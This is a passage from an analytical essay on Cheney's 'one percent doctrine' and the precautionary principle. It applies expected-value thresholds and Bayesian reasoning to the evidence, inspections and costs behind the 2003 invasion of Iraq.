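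Pakistan detained both men on October 23, 2001, at American request. By the time Cheney spoke the following month, the two governments had already acted on the suspicion, with very little downside.

Both men admitted meeting bin Laden, but accounts differ on what they told him. In December 2001 the White House said that leaders of the charity had discussed chemical, biological and nuclear weapons with him, and that Mahmood had explained what infrastructure a nuclear program needs. Tenet later wrote that the CIA had heard the meeting was about how al-Qaeda should go about building a nuclear device, according to Dawn's *Al Qaeda desperate to acquire N bomb*. Fox News' *Pakistani nuke scientist met with bin Laden son says* reported that Mahmood's son at first told the Associated Press that, to his knowledge, his father had never discussed nuclear technology with bin Laden. Lawrence Journal-World's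 *Bin Laden sought Pakistani’s help to make nuclear weapons* reported that by December 2002 the son was saying bin Laden had asked for help with a bomb and his father had refused. Years later, in Dawn's *N scientist confesses to meeting Osama*, Mahmood said he had only wanted money for a technical college in Kabul. According to a book that Rediff (2008) summarized, the two scientists spent three days with bin Laden and the talks ended inconclusively.

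Pakistani officials insisted that the pair lacked the knowledge to build a weapon. One put the chance that they had given the Taliban nuclear arms at less than zero. But Albright and Higgins note that other Pakistani officials told the *New York Times* not to take such denials at face value.

Whether scientists were helping al-Qaeda depends on what counts as help. The White House believed by December that a talk about infrastructure had taken place, so if that counts, the probability was far above 1 percent. The probability of help that would have produced a bomb was far lower, because al-Qaeda would still have needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Anyone who applies a threshold to "a 1 percent chance that scientists are helping" has to decide which kind of help the 1 percent refers to.

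### A threshold or a certainty

Cheney's remark has two possible meanings. On the threshold reading, he meant that a 1 percent chance is enough to justify acting, which is correct if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. On the certainty reading, he meant that once the chance reaches 1 percent, the government should respond as if the threat were certain.

In the earlier example, a strike costs 20 and is sure to prevent a loss of 100, so the threshold for striking is a probability of 20 percent. At a probability of 1 percent, the expected loss is 1, and the government should not strike. Under the certainty reading, it ignores the odds, compares 20 with 100, and strikes. It accepts a cost of 20 to avert an expected loss of 1, and the same reasoning would justify a strike that cost 99.

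The table applies this to the range of responses discussed earlier, with the same invented costs and chances of success.

| Response | Expected loss if the threat were certain | Expected loss at a probability of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1 |
| Closer watching | 90.2 | 1.1 |
| Inspection | 76 | 1.8 |
| Sanctions | 73 | 3.7 |
| Sabotage | 66 | 6.6 |
| Air strike | 40 | 20.2 |
| Invasion | 62 | 57.1 |

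Officials who treat the threat as certain look at the middle column and choose the air strike. The right-hand column gives the losses they should expect, which are about twenty times as high for the air strike as for doing nothing.

Treating a 1 percent chance as certain has the same effect as multiplying the stake by 100. If the stake were 10,000 instead of 100, a 1 percent chance of losing it would be an expected loss of 100, and the middle column would be correct. This might be a useful correction for somebody who has badly underestimated the harm of a nuclear attack, but somebody who already has the harm right will overstate it a hundredfold.

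Cheney's wording mostly supports the certainty reading. His instruction to treat something as a certainty "in terms of our response" concerns how strongly to respond, whereas a threshold only determines whether to respond. His dismissal of analysis also supports this reading, because a government with a 1 percent threshold would need very good analysts to distinguish a 1 percent chance from a chance of one in a thousand.

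Some evidence supports the threshold reading. Time quotes Cheney, again from Suskind's book, as calling the problem a "low-probability, high-impact event", which at least covers both the odds and the harm. Suskind has used both readings. He told The American Prospect that the doctrine made mere suspicion the threshold for using American power, but in the book he wrote of acting as if the threat were certain. Cheney, speaking in a frightening meeting, may also have meant only that everybody should take the report very seriously.

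The choice of reading matters even when the stakes are enormous. With a stake of 10,000 and a loss of 20 from striking, the threshold is 0.2 percent, so at a probability of 1 percent a strike is much better than never striking. But if inspectors could settle the question, waiting for them would be better still, as long as the chance of losing the opportunity to strike stayed below about 20 percent. An official who treats the threat as certain sees no reason to wait, because there seems to be nothing left to find out.

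An official who treats every threat above 1 percent as certain also cannot rank one threat above another. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, writing in the London Review of Books, recalled that American authorities came to suspect al-Qaeda of hiding the coordinates of targets inside digital pictures. Soldiers flooded Grand Central Station in New York at various times in 2003 because of such suspicions, which came to nothing. Waldron argued that the 1 percent threshold forced the security services to rush to respond to every threat at once.

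### Four premises

The case for acting at 1 percent can survive without the certainty reading, but it needs four premises:

1. The harm would be far greater than anything else at stake.
2. Acting would prevent it.
3. Acting carries no comparable risk.
4. Few threats reach 1 percent, so a government can afford to act on all of them.

Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, give the example of an attack that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would kill 500,000 people. The expected loss is 5,000 deaths a year, but they would count it as even worse because people mind one huge disaster more than the same number of separate deaths. So it would be foolish to ignore a threat merely because it is improbable. If the whole risk were a single 1 percent chance of 500,000 deaths, a government that counted only lives could accept up to 5,000 deaths from a response that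 was sure to work.

But the 1 percent in Cheney's remark was the chance that scientists were helping al-Qaeda, not the chance that a bomb would go off. As with state weapons programs, the stake should account for the chance that no attack would follow. If one such collaboration in ten would have ended in an attack, the stake was 50,000 deaths, and a response that caused up to 500 deaths would have been acceptable.

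The harm is also less exceptional than the argument requires. In *Summer Reading*, the programmer and author Charles Petzold (2006) asked why a 1 percent chance of devastating climate change did not call for the same response. President George W. Bush had opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, partly because scientific knowledge was incomplete. This suggests that officials invoked the rule for threats they already wanted to act on, though it does not prove the rule wrong.

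#### Whether acting would prevent the harm

Arresting two scientists could close only one of al-Qaeda's routes to a bomb. In *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, the former CIA officer Mowatt-Larssen (2010) described a patient, decade-long effort to steal or build a nuclear device, alongside an anthrax project. In the foreword, the political scientist Graham Allison wrote that al-Qaeda gave separate cells separate tasks so that the failure of one would not end the whole effort. This supports Cheney's alarm, since the intent was real and lasting. It also weakens the case for any single drastic action, because the evidence must meet a higher threshold to justify a response that removes only part of the danger.

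Terrorists also adapt. Stern and Wiener point out that when airports installed metal detectors, terrorists found other ways to attack planes, and when governments put concrete barriers around embassies, they used larger bombs. An estimate of what an action will prevent is too high if it assumes the other side won't adapt.

#### The risks of acting

Environmental regulators had been arguing for years about a similar rule, the precautionary principle. Under its basic form, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to act against serious or irreversible harm. The version in the Rio Declaration of 1992 calls only for "cost-effective" measures. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, so a company must show that its chemical is safe before selling it.

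Stern and Wiener argue that the Bush administration's National Security Strategy of September 2002 applied this principle to terrorism. Bush warned that waiting for threats to fully materialize means waiting too long. They compare this warning to a remark Europe's environment commissioner made the same year, that if you smell smoke, you don't wait for the house to burn down. People on the left tend to favor precaution against pollution and oppose it in war, while people on the right tend to do the opposite. Stern and Wiener expected their argument to make both sides uncomfortable.

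Their main objection is that precautions create risks of their own. A war kills civilians, and it may bring the enemy new recruits. Israel stopped demolishing the homes of Palestinian militants' relatives after its analysts found that the practice inspired more terrorism. The tallies Stern and Wiener collected put civilian deaths from the war in Afghanistan at roughly 3,300 by May 2003, and from the war in Iraq at about 24,000 by June 2005. An earlier survey in *The Lancet* put the Iraqi figure at around 100,000.

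A 1 percent threshold requires the harm prevented to be at least 100 times the harm done, counting only civilian deaths and assuming that the war is certain to remove the danger. By the counts above, a war like the one in Afghanistan would require a threat to at least 330,000 lives, and a nuclear attack on a large city could kill that many. A war like the one in Iraq would require a threat to at least 2.4 million lives on the lowest count of civilian deaths and 10 million on the highest.

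In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the law professor Cass Sunstein called the strong form of that principle "literally paralyzing" because it forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between. The one percent doctrine has the same defect. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that scientists in Pakistan are building a bomb for terrorists, and a 1 percent chance that an American raid to stop them would bring down the government of a country with nuclear weapons. If officials must treat both dangers as certain, they are required both to raid and not to raid. They can resolve the contradiction only by comparing the two dangers, which is the analysis that Cheney had set aside.

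Stern and Wiener conclude that the public argument over whether a threat is "real" focuses on the wrong question, because a response may be justified even when the threat is uncertain, and may do more harm than a real threat would. They propose a full review of each precaution, weighing the danger it reduces and any side benefits against its cost and the new dangers it creates. The White House already required such a review before it approved a costly health or environmental rule, but Stern and Wiener found no equivalent for a war and urged the government to create one.

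#### How many threats reach 1 percent

In his ABC News column *Who's Counting*, the mathematician John Allen Paulos (2006) objected that someone will judge a huge number of threats to be at least 1 percent likely, and that the results of military action are terrible and irrevocable. If intelligence agencies have 100 suspicions, each with a 1 percent chance of being right, a government that acts on all of them will on average strike 99 innocent targets and one guilty one. If each strike causes a loss of 20 and each real threat would cause a loss of 100, the government will cause a loss of 2,000 to prevent an average loss of 100.

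Nearly any suspicion could meet a 1 percent threshold, which would let officials act whenever they like. On the scale that American intelligence analysts use today, 1 percent is the lowest value in the "almost no chance" range. Petzold observed that any hunch has some probability of being right, and that once it has passed the threshold there seems to be no need to investigate further. A writer in Washington Monthly argued that the administration obviously did not react to every 1 percent threat, so the doctrine served mainly as an excuse for ignoring unwelcome analysis.

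Paulos also imagined people following Cheney's rule in daily life. A doctor orders chemotherapy for a woman with a sore throat and fatigue, because she has a 1 percent chance of having cancer and more tests would take too long. A gambler bets his house on rolling a twelve, which has a chance of almost 3 percent. A young man in a bar shoots a stranger who stares at him, because the stranger might be about to shoot.

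The doctor and the gambler are following the certainty reading. On the threshold reading, the gambler would turn down the bet unless he stood to win more than 35 times his stake, and the doctor would run the tests first. The man in the bar is wrong on either reading, unless he cares vastly more about his own life than about the stranger's. If he counts the two lives equally, his threshold is at least 50 percent. Paulos grants that a probability below 1 percent can be enough, since doctors routinely vaccinate patients against diseases they are less likely than that to catch. A vaccination costs little and rarely does harm, so its threshold can be very low.

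Judis (2006), in *Panic Attack*, asked what would happen if other countries adopted the doctrine, and feared a succession of wars, for instance between India and Pakistan. He proposed basing foreign policy instead on what is likely "or at least genuinely possible". Neither test works as a rule, because a 5 percent chance of a nuclear attack is unlikely but worth a great deal to prevent, and "genuinely possible" does not distinguish 5 percent from one in a million.

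### Defending a low threshold

Sunstein criticized the precautionary principle but defended a narrower version in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), under which governments take precautions against the worst case when it would be a catastrophe. He gave three grounds for this version. The first is that people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. The second is that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. The third is the difference between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not.

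His point about expected value is the best defense of Cheney's remark. People tend to round small probabilities down to zero, and a vice president who hears that terrorists may be getting help with a bomb should not let his officials do so. The point about delay fits climate change better than it fits Washington in late 2001, when the danger after the September 11 attacks was haste. Stern and Wiener note that people tend to neglect rare disasters until one happens and then to overestimate the chance of another.

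Nobody could have calculated the chance that Mahmood was helping bin Laden, and the figure of 1 percent was surely a way of saying "very small". Concentrating on the worst case has some appeal when the odds are unknown, but the same reasoning applies to the worst case of a war, whose odds are no better known.

Sunstein's other proposal from that year, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), was that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Detaining and questioning the Pakistani scientists was such an option. It took few resources, produced information, and left every stronger response available, whereas an invasion uses the option up. Sunstein did not endorse the one percent doctrine, and Waldron reports his objection that it leaves out the costs of the response.

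In *What Caused the Iraq War*, the Yale political scientists Debs and Monteiro (2013) defend the doctrine as a rational response to higher stakes, though they do not defend its results. They argue that after September 11, American leaders considered an Iraqi bomb more dangerous than they had before, partly because Iraq might give one to terrorists. In their account, these leaders had also lost faith in the intelligence agencies' ability to warn them in time, and they expected a war to cost "orders of magnitude" less than deterring a nuclear-armed Iraq.

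Two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100, so leaders who believed this and expected the war to succeed would have had a threshold of about 1 percent. Leaders who distrust future warnings also have a sound reason to act sooner, because they are more likely to lose the opportunity if they wait. But these arguments support only the threshold reading. Debs and Monteiro also write that the United States acted as if an Iraqi bomb were all but certain, and a government with stakes that high had no need to pretend that it was.

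Debs and Monteiro show that the decision could have followed logically from what the leaders believed, but not that those beliefs were reasonable. Almost any war looks rational if its planners rate the danger high enough and the cost low enough. They acknowledge that their framework cannot explain why the administration saw the stakes as it did, and they say that explaining the decision does not mean endorsing it.

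The belief about cost could have been checked at the time. According to Stern and Wiener, the administration appeared to expect the war in Iraq to cost less than $100 billion. In 2002, before the war began, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that it would cost $99 billion if it was short and favorable and $1.9 trillion if it was long and unfavorable. If the threshold is 1 percent at the lower figure, it rises to 19 percent at the higher one.

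## Iraq in 2002 and 2003: who had to prove what

Most of the public argument about invading Iraq was about evidence, especially who had to provide it. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and it usually falls on the government that wants to attack. In the six months before the invasion of March 2003, the United States argued that the burden fell on Iraq, which had to prove that it had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs.

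### How the burden moved to Iraq

The White House's National Security Strategy of September 2002 relaxed the requirement that a threat be imminent. Its chapter on weapons of mass destruction, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, noted that lawyers had often looked for a visible mobilization of forces before they accepted a first strike. The administration wanted to adapt the concept of imminent threat because it expected no such warning from terrorists and "rogue states". It argued that the greater the threat, the greater the risk of inaction, even if nobody knew when or where the enemy would attack.

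This agrees with the formula for the action threshold, in which p* falls as the loss from an unstopped program rises. But the strategy mentioned only doubt about the time and place of an attack. In Iraq's case there was also doubt about whether the weapons existed, and the strategy did not specify how much of that doubt a president should accept.

Bush (2002) went further on October 7 in *Address to the Nation on Iraq From Cincinnati, Ohio*. He said that America could not wait for "the final proof, the smoking gun", which could come as a mushroom cloud, and that it had "every reason to assume the worst". He treated uncertainty about how close Saddam Hussein was to a nuclear weapon as a reason to act, saying "we don't know exactly, and that's the problem". He also said he would not stake "one American life" on trusting Saddam. Taken literally, that sets the threshold for acting at zero, since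 any chance of a hidden weapon puts some life at risk. It also ignores the American lives that a war would put at risk.

On November 8 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, printed in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002). The resolution declared that Iraq was already in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq had 30 days to submit a complete declaration of its weapons programs and its other chemical, biological and nuclear programs. False statements or omissions in the declaration, and failure to cooperate fully, would be a further breach, so Iraq could violate the resolution even if it had no forbidden weapons.

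Council members disagreed about what should follow a breach. France and Russia had worried that the original American and British draft set too low a threshold for military action, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*. France welcomed the final text because it removed any "automaticity" in the use of force. The American representative said nothing in the text prevented a country from defending itself against Iraq.

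Secretary of State Colin Powell gave the clearest statement of the reversed burden on February 5, 2003. In *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003), he said that the Council had "placed the burden on Iraq" and that inspectors "are not detectives". He said Iraq would argue that the equipment it was buying had legitimate uses, but asked why anyone should give it the benefit of the doubt, given its history. James Phillips of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defended the speech in *Powell's U.N. Speech* (2003). Phillips conceded that the speech had revealed no smoking gun, but wrote that Powell only had to prove that Iraq was not cooperating.

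Powell also told the Council that the United States had "no indication" that Saddam had ever abandoned his nuclear weapons program. A month later Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported no indication that Iraq had revived one. Somebody who knew nothing about Iraq could truthfully have said both, so whichever side had to prove its case would lose, whether Iraq had to prove that it had stopped or the United States had to prove that Iraq had started again.

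### Breaking the rules and having the weapons

As a test of compliance, the burden of proof on Iraq was reasonable. The 1991 ceasefire required Iraq to disclose its weapons, and Iraq knew more about them than anybody else and had lied about them before. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, accepted that Iraq bore this burden. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) said that supplying the missing evidence might not always be easy for Iraq, but that finding it was not the inspectors' task. He pointed to South Africa, which had cooperated wholeheartedly with inspectors for two years and convinced the world that it had dismantled its nuclear weapons.

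Deciding whether to go to war is a different matter. A tax office can require people to keep receipts and charge them more if they have none, but it shouldn't conclude that everyone without receipts is hiding wealth. A supporter of the war could argue that enforcing the Council's demands was valuable in itself, and Bush warned that the UN would otherwise prove irrelevant. That value counts as a benefit of acting, but it doesn't make the weapons any more likely to exist.

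Iraq's failure to account for its old weapons was some evidence that it still had them, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether Iraq could have accounted for them if it no longer had them. Iraq maintained that it had destroyed many of these weapons in the summer of 1991, without inspectors present. Blix reported that an Iraqi document suggested some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for, and warned the Council not to jump to the conclusion that they existed. Iraq proposed measuring the anthrax and nerve-agent ingredients that it said it had poured into the ground, but Blix's experts were not very hopeful that anyone could still measure them.

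Suppose a state with hidden weapons would fail to account for all its weapons 95 times in 100, and a state that had destroyed its weapons but kept poor records would fail 70 times in 100. Failure would then raise the probability of hidden weapons from 50 percent to only 58 percent. The gap in Iraq's accounting was ambiguous evidence, though Bush described the missing biological agents as "a massive stockpile".

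Iraq could have done more to help the inspectors. It did not give them the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying the chemical weapons until February 12. In March, Blix said that if Iraq knew who had done the work, it surely also had records of the quantities. This reluctance counted against Iraq, though Saddam also had reasons for it unrelated to hiding weapons.

### What the October 2002 estimate said

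In the National Intelligence Estimate *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the US intelligence agencies jointly judged that Saddam had no nuclear weapon and not enough material to make one, but that Iraq would probably have one before the end of the decade "if left unchecked". Most agencies believed that Iraq had begun to rebuild its nuclear program around December 1998, when the previous inspectors left.

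The estimate listed confidence levels for some of its judgments. Representative Peter King put them into the *Congressional Record* the following summer to defend Bush, and the table follows the version in King (2003), *Key Judgments*.

| Judgment | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Iraq is continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs, and expanding some of them | High |
| Iraq has forbidden chemical and biological weapons | High |
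| Iraq could build a nuclear weapon within months to a year of obtaining enough weapons-grade material | High |
| Iraq has no nuclear weapon yet but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate |
| When Saddam would use weapons of mass destruction | Low |
| Whether he would secretly attack the United States, or in desperation share weapons with al-Qaeda | Low |

The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) dissented on the nuclear program. It agreed that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep up the relevant capabilities. But it did not think the known activities made "a compelling case" that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to get the bomb. INR wrote that Iraq might be making such an effort, but that the evidence was inadequate to conclude that it was. INR therefore left the burden of proof on whoever claimed that a program existed.

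Much of the disagreement concerned high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium, and cited them as part of "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear program. The Energy Department, which employed the government's technical experts, agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the program but judged that the tubes were probably not for it. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) thought they were most likely for artillery rockets. It also called the claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

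The public saw less of this doubt. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that the unclassified version of the estimate omitted the dissents of INR, the Energy Department and the Air Force on these subjects, and referred instead to what "most analysts" believed. It also omitted the box of confidence levels. In Cincinnati, Bush said that Iraq could have a nuclear weapon in less than a year if it produced, bought or stole enough highly enriched uranium. He did not mention that the agencies expected Iraq to need until 2007 to 2009 if it could not get the material abroad.

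The agencies were most confident about what Iraq had and least confident about what Saddam would do with it. The danger that Bush stressed, an Iraqi weapon in the hands of terrorists, depended on what Saddam would do. According to the estimate, Iraq seemed for now to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States, but would probably attempt one if it believed that a threat to the regime's survival was imminent or unavoidable. An invasion was the most likely way to create that belief, so going to war risked provoking such an attack.

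### What the inspectors found

Inspectors returned to Iraq on November 27, 2002, after four years away. Blix's commission, UNMOVIC, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA looked for nuclear work.

| Period reported | UNMOVIC | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| To January 27, 2003 | – | 139 inspections at about 106 sites |
| To February 14 | More than 400 inspections at more than 300 sites | – |
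| To about March 1 (UNMOVIC) or March 7 (IAEA) | More than 550 inspections at about 350 sites | 218 inspections at 141 sites |
| To March 17 | – | 237 inspections at about 148 sites |

The January figures come from a United Nations summary of ElBaradei's briefing. UNMOVIC's figures for the end of February come from its quarterly report, as republished by Scoop. The final tally is in the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003).

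Blix told the Council on February 14 that his teams had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a small number of empty chemical munitions that Iraq should have declared and destroyed. Iraq almost always let inspectors in promptly, and they had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going. But an international panel of experts concluded that the Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometers, although Iraq had argued otherwise.

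On March 7, Blix (2003) reported in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* that Iraq had so far destroyed 34 of these missiles under supervision. "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks," he said. Inspectors had followed up reports of mobile germ-weapons factories and found mobile food-testing laboratories and seed-processing equipment. They had found no underground weapons plants where they used ground-penetrating radar. Blix also said Iraq had taken more initiatives since the end of January, but he would not call its cooperation "immediate", as the resolution required.

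The nuclear inspectors had more definite results. In the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (2003), his briefing of February 14, ElBaradei said that he had found no evidence of forbidden nuclear activity but could not yet reach a conclusion on several questions. Three weeks later, in an update under the same title, the IAEA answered some of them:

- **The aluminum tubes** were not likely to have been for centrifuges, and Iraq would very probably have been unable to redesign them for that use. Powell had asked why anyone would keep refining the specifications of a rocket that would soon blow up. Iraqi design papers and committee minutes supplied a reason. Engineers had copied the dimensions of a few imported rockets, the copies had worked badly, and successive committees had changed the specifications.
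- **The documents about uranium from Niger** were not authentic.
- **The magnets** that Iraq had declared could not be used directly in centrifuges, though the agency was still looking into Iraq's plans to make its own.

After three months of intrusive inspections, ElBaradei concluded that there was no "plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons program. But his agency's final report says that the inspections stopped before it had time to complete its assessment.

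### Why finding nothing changed so little

An empty site should be more reassuring the more likely inspectors were to find a real program. The table starts from a 90 percent probability that Iraq had one.

| Chance that inspectors would find a real program | Probability of a program after they find nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 95% | 31% |

American officials believed that this chance was low. Powell reminded the Council that inspectors had missed a large Iraqi nuclear program before 1991, and he described trucks moving equipment out of close to 30 sites before the new inspectors arrived. A few days before the war, the Congressional Research Service (2003) observed that judgments about Iraq's compliance might rest less on evidence than on assumptions about how well inspections worked. The table shows how such assumptions could lead two people who read the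 same inspection reports to 82 percent and 31 percent.

When inspectors find nothing, low confidence in them is a reason to leave the estimated likelihood of a weapons program almost unchanged, but never to raise it. If finding chemical shells in a bunker would make a program more likely, then finding the bunker empty must make it less likely, at least slightly. Powell came close to denying this when he showed the Council two satellite pictures of bunkers at Taji, a munitions depot. He said that a decontamination truck and a guard post in the earlier picture proved that the bunkers held chemical weapons. In the later one, the truck was gone and the bunkers were clean as inspectors arrived, so he suspected that somebody had warned Iraq. Blix replied that the pictures were taken several weeks apart and that the movement at the site could "just as easily" have been routine.

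The more inspections found nothing, the less likely an Iraqi weapons program should have seemed. If each of 400 inspections had an independent 1 percent chance of finding a real program, together they would have had a 98 percent chance, and finding nothing would have cut the probability of a program from 90 percent to 14 percent. But the inspections were not independent, because if Iraq was good at hiding things, it could have fooled the inspectors everywhere in the same way. Searches based on tips from foreign intelligence agencies were better tests than the others. One tip led to documents on laser enrichment in a private home. Others led to sites with nothing forbidden, and each of those failures was a reason to trust the agencies' other information less.

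For nuclear weapons, the officials' doubts had even less support. ElBaradei said in February that intrusive inspections could establish whether a state had a nuclear weapons program even without its full cooperation. Enriching uranium takes large industrial plants, and the IAEA had found that industry at most Iraqi sites had decayed. It had also discredited some of the evidence for a program. Suppose an official put the chance of a nuclear program at 80 percent, partly because the tubes had doubled the odds. Without the tubes, the chance falls to 67 percent. If the inspectors also had an 80 percent chance of finding a real program and found none, it falls to 29 percent.

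The US agencies did not revise their October estimate before the war. The estimate was defensible in October, when no inspectors were in Iraq, but much less so in March.

### Whether there was time to wait

Blix told the Council on March 7 that the remaining disarmament tasks would take "not... years, nor weeks, but months". The inspectors left on March 18, and the war began the next day.

By the agencies' own estimate, a few months' delay would have made little difference to the nuclear threat. Unless Iraq got weapons-grade material from abroad, they did not expect it to have a bomb before 2007, or before 2005 in a scenario they called much less likely. Bush had called waiting "the riskiest of all options", because Saddam would grow stronger. That might have been a good argument against waiting for years, but it gave little reason not to wait until the autumn while inspectors were working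 across the country and Iraq was destroying missiles. The danger that Iraq might give terrorists a chemical or biological weapon was more immediate, because the agencies believed it already had such weapons. But Iraq had supposedly had them for years, and the agencies thought it more likely to hand them over if war came.

Waiting also had a downside, because the United States had more than 200,000 troops in the region and could not keep them there indefinitely. Sending them home could have ended Iraq's cooperation, which Blix thought might well be due to strong outside pressure. In the earlier example, where a war causes a loss of 20 units and prevents a loss of 100, conclusive inspections with a 1 percent chance of waiting too long would save 4.4 units if the probability of a program is 75 percent. Keeping the army in place during inspections would therefore be worthwhile if the loss from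 doing so were no more than about a fifth of the loss from the war.

UN News reported after Powell's speech that France had proposed doubling or tripling the number of inspectors. Blix was lukewarm about adding that many and told the Council he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look.

The case against waiting is stronger if the inspections could not have changed the decision. If a government put the probability that Iraq had a program at 75 percent, a report of no program from inspectors who were right 90 percent of the time would have cut it to 25 percent. The government would still have attacked if its threshold was 20 percent, but not if it was 40 percent. The value of further inspections therefore depended partly on the harm and expense of the war, which help determine the threshold.

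### What the war was expected to cost and what it cost

In December 2002 the White House budget director, Mitch Daniels, estimated that a war would cost $50 billion to $60 billion. Nordhaus's range, given earlier, also covered wider economic damage, such as higher oil prices. By 2014 Congress had provided about $815 billion for operations in Iraq. Brown University's Costs of War project estimated in 2023 that the United States had spent $1.79 trillion on its wars in Iraq and Syria.

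The next table converts these amounts into thresholds, on the assumption that an unstopped Iraqi program would have caused an expected loss of $2 trillion and that the invasion was certain to prevent that loss. The $2 trillion figure is invented, and doubling it would halve every threshold.

| Cost of the war | Threshold for invading |
|---|---|
| $60 billion (Daniels, upper figure) | 3% |
| $99 billion (Nordhaus, short war) | 5% |
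| $815 billion (provided by 2014) | 41% |
| $1.79 trillion (Costs of War, including Syria) | 90% |
| $1.9 trillion (Nordhaus, long war) | 95% |

Including medical care for veterans through 2050 raises the Costs of War total to $2.89 trillion. On these assumptions, that is more than the bomb would have cost, so the United States should not have invaded even if it had been certain that the program existed.

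It is fair to judge the decision by Nordhaus's range of costs because he published it before the war. An official who considered his short and long wars equally likely would have expected a cost of about $1 trillion and should have had a threshold of 50 percent, rather than the 3 percent that Daniels's figure implies.

Counting deaths leads to a similar result. Nearly 4,500 American troops died. Iraq Body Count, a group that compiles deaths from news reports and official records, documented more than 110,000 civilian deaths from violence by the time American forces left in December 2011. A household survey by Hagopian and colleagues, published in 2013, estimated that the war caused about 405,000 deaths, including indirect ones such as those from failing health care. The estimate was very imprecise, with a range of 48,000 to 751,000.

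Given a 75 percent probability that Iraq had a program and the 110,000 documented deaths, the invasion would have saved more lives than it took only if stopping an actual program prevented more than about 147,000 deaths on average. If one such program in ten would have led to an attack, that attack would have had to kill about 1.5 million people. The number rises to 5.4 million if the survey's central figure is used instead of the documented count.

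In his Cincinnati speech, Bush answered fears that removing Saddam would bring instability by saying that the situation "could hardly get worse" for the people of Iraq. Saddam had killed a great many of his own people, and it was reasonable to count an end to that as a benefit. But assuming that a war could not make things worse left the largest harm, the harm to Iraqis, out of the calculation.

### Why not North Korea?

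The evidence against North Korea was much stronger than the evidence against Iraq. In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment program. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. If the United States had chosen which country to attack by the probability of a weapons program, it would have attacked North Korea first.

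Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States treated Iraq and North Korea differently because it expected a war with North Korea to be far more destructive. North Korea could have inflicted heavy losses on the United States and its allies with conventional weapons, in what they call its "sea of fire" strategy, while American leaders expected Iraq to be as easy to defeat as in 1991. They also argue that a North Korean bomb would have changed less, because the United States already had few options against North Korea. A commenter on their post doubted this second argument, since North Korea might one day put a nuclear weapon on a missile that could reach the western United States.

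The expected harm of each war is enough to explain why the United States invaded Iraq and not North Korea. If a war with North Korea would have done 120 units of harm and the bomb 100, the threshold is 120 percent, and no evidence could have justified attacking. This reasoning supports leaving North Korea alone better than it supports invading Iraq, because the two countries looked so different partly as a result of officials badly underestimating the harm a war in Iraq would do.

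### What the searches and inquiries found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large team of mainly American specialists, searched the country for the weapons. It reported in 2004 that Saddam had ended his nuclear program in 1991 and that it had found no sign of a concerted effort to restart it. Iraq had also destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and the group found only a few old shells. Iraq had abandoned its biological program by about 1996. The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to recover these capabilities once sanctions ended, though it found no formal plan to do so.

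The missing chemical stockpile was mostly a gap in the records. INR had come closest to the truth about nuclear weapons. It judged that Saddam wanted them but that nobody had shown he was running a program to build them. Even so, it credited Iraq with more nuclear activity than the searchers found.

Three official inquiries considered how certain the governments had been:

- **The Butler review** of British intelligence (2004) found that the government's public dossier of September 2002 had put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. The dossier left out warnings about how thin the evidence was, so readers may have thought that it was firmer than it was.
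- **The Robb-Silberman commission**, which Bush appointed, reported in 2005. Its *Case Study* on Iraq examined the October 2002 estimate, and the commission told Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. It criticized them for failing to make clear how little good intelligence they had, and found no evidence that political pressure had changed their conclusions.
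- **The Chilcot inquiry** (2016) found that British leaders had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified". It also concluded that Britain joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options for disarmament, and that war was not a last resort in March 2003.

The inquiries found that the evidence had never supported the near certainty with which officials spoke. Powell had told the Security Council that his claims were "not assertions" but "facts". This overconfidence was a worse fault than being wrong, because an analyst who is 70 percent sure should be wrong three times in ten, and Iraq could have been one of those times.

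### Whether better intelligence would have stopped the war

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the intelligence failure for the CIA, thought that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but not reversed their conclusion. In a passage that Debs and Monteiro quote, he wrote that no one could responsibly have judged that the programs had ceased. He also doubted that a more cautious estimate would have changed the policy.

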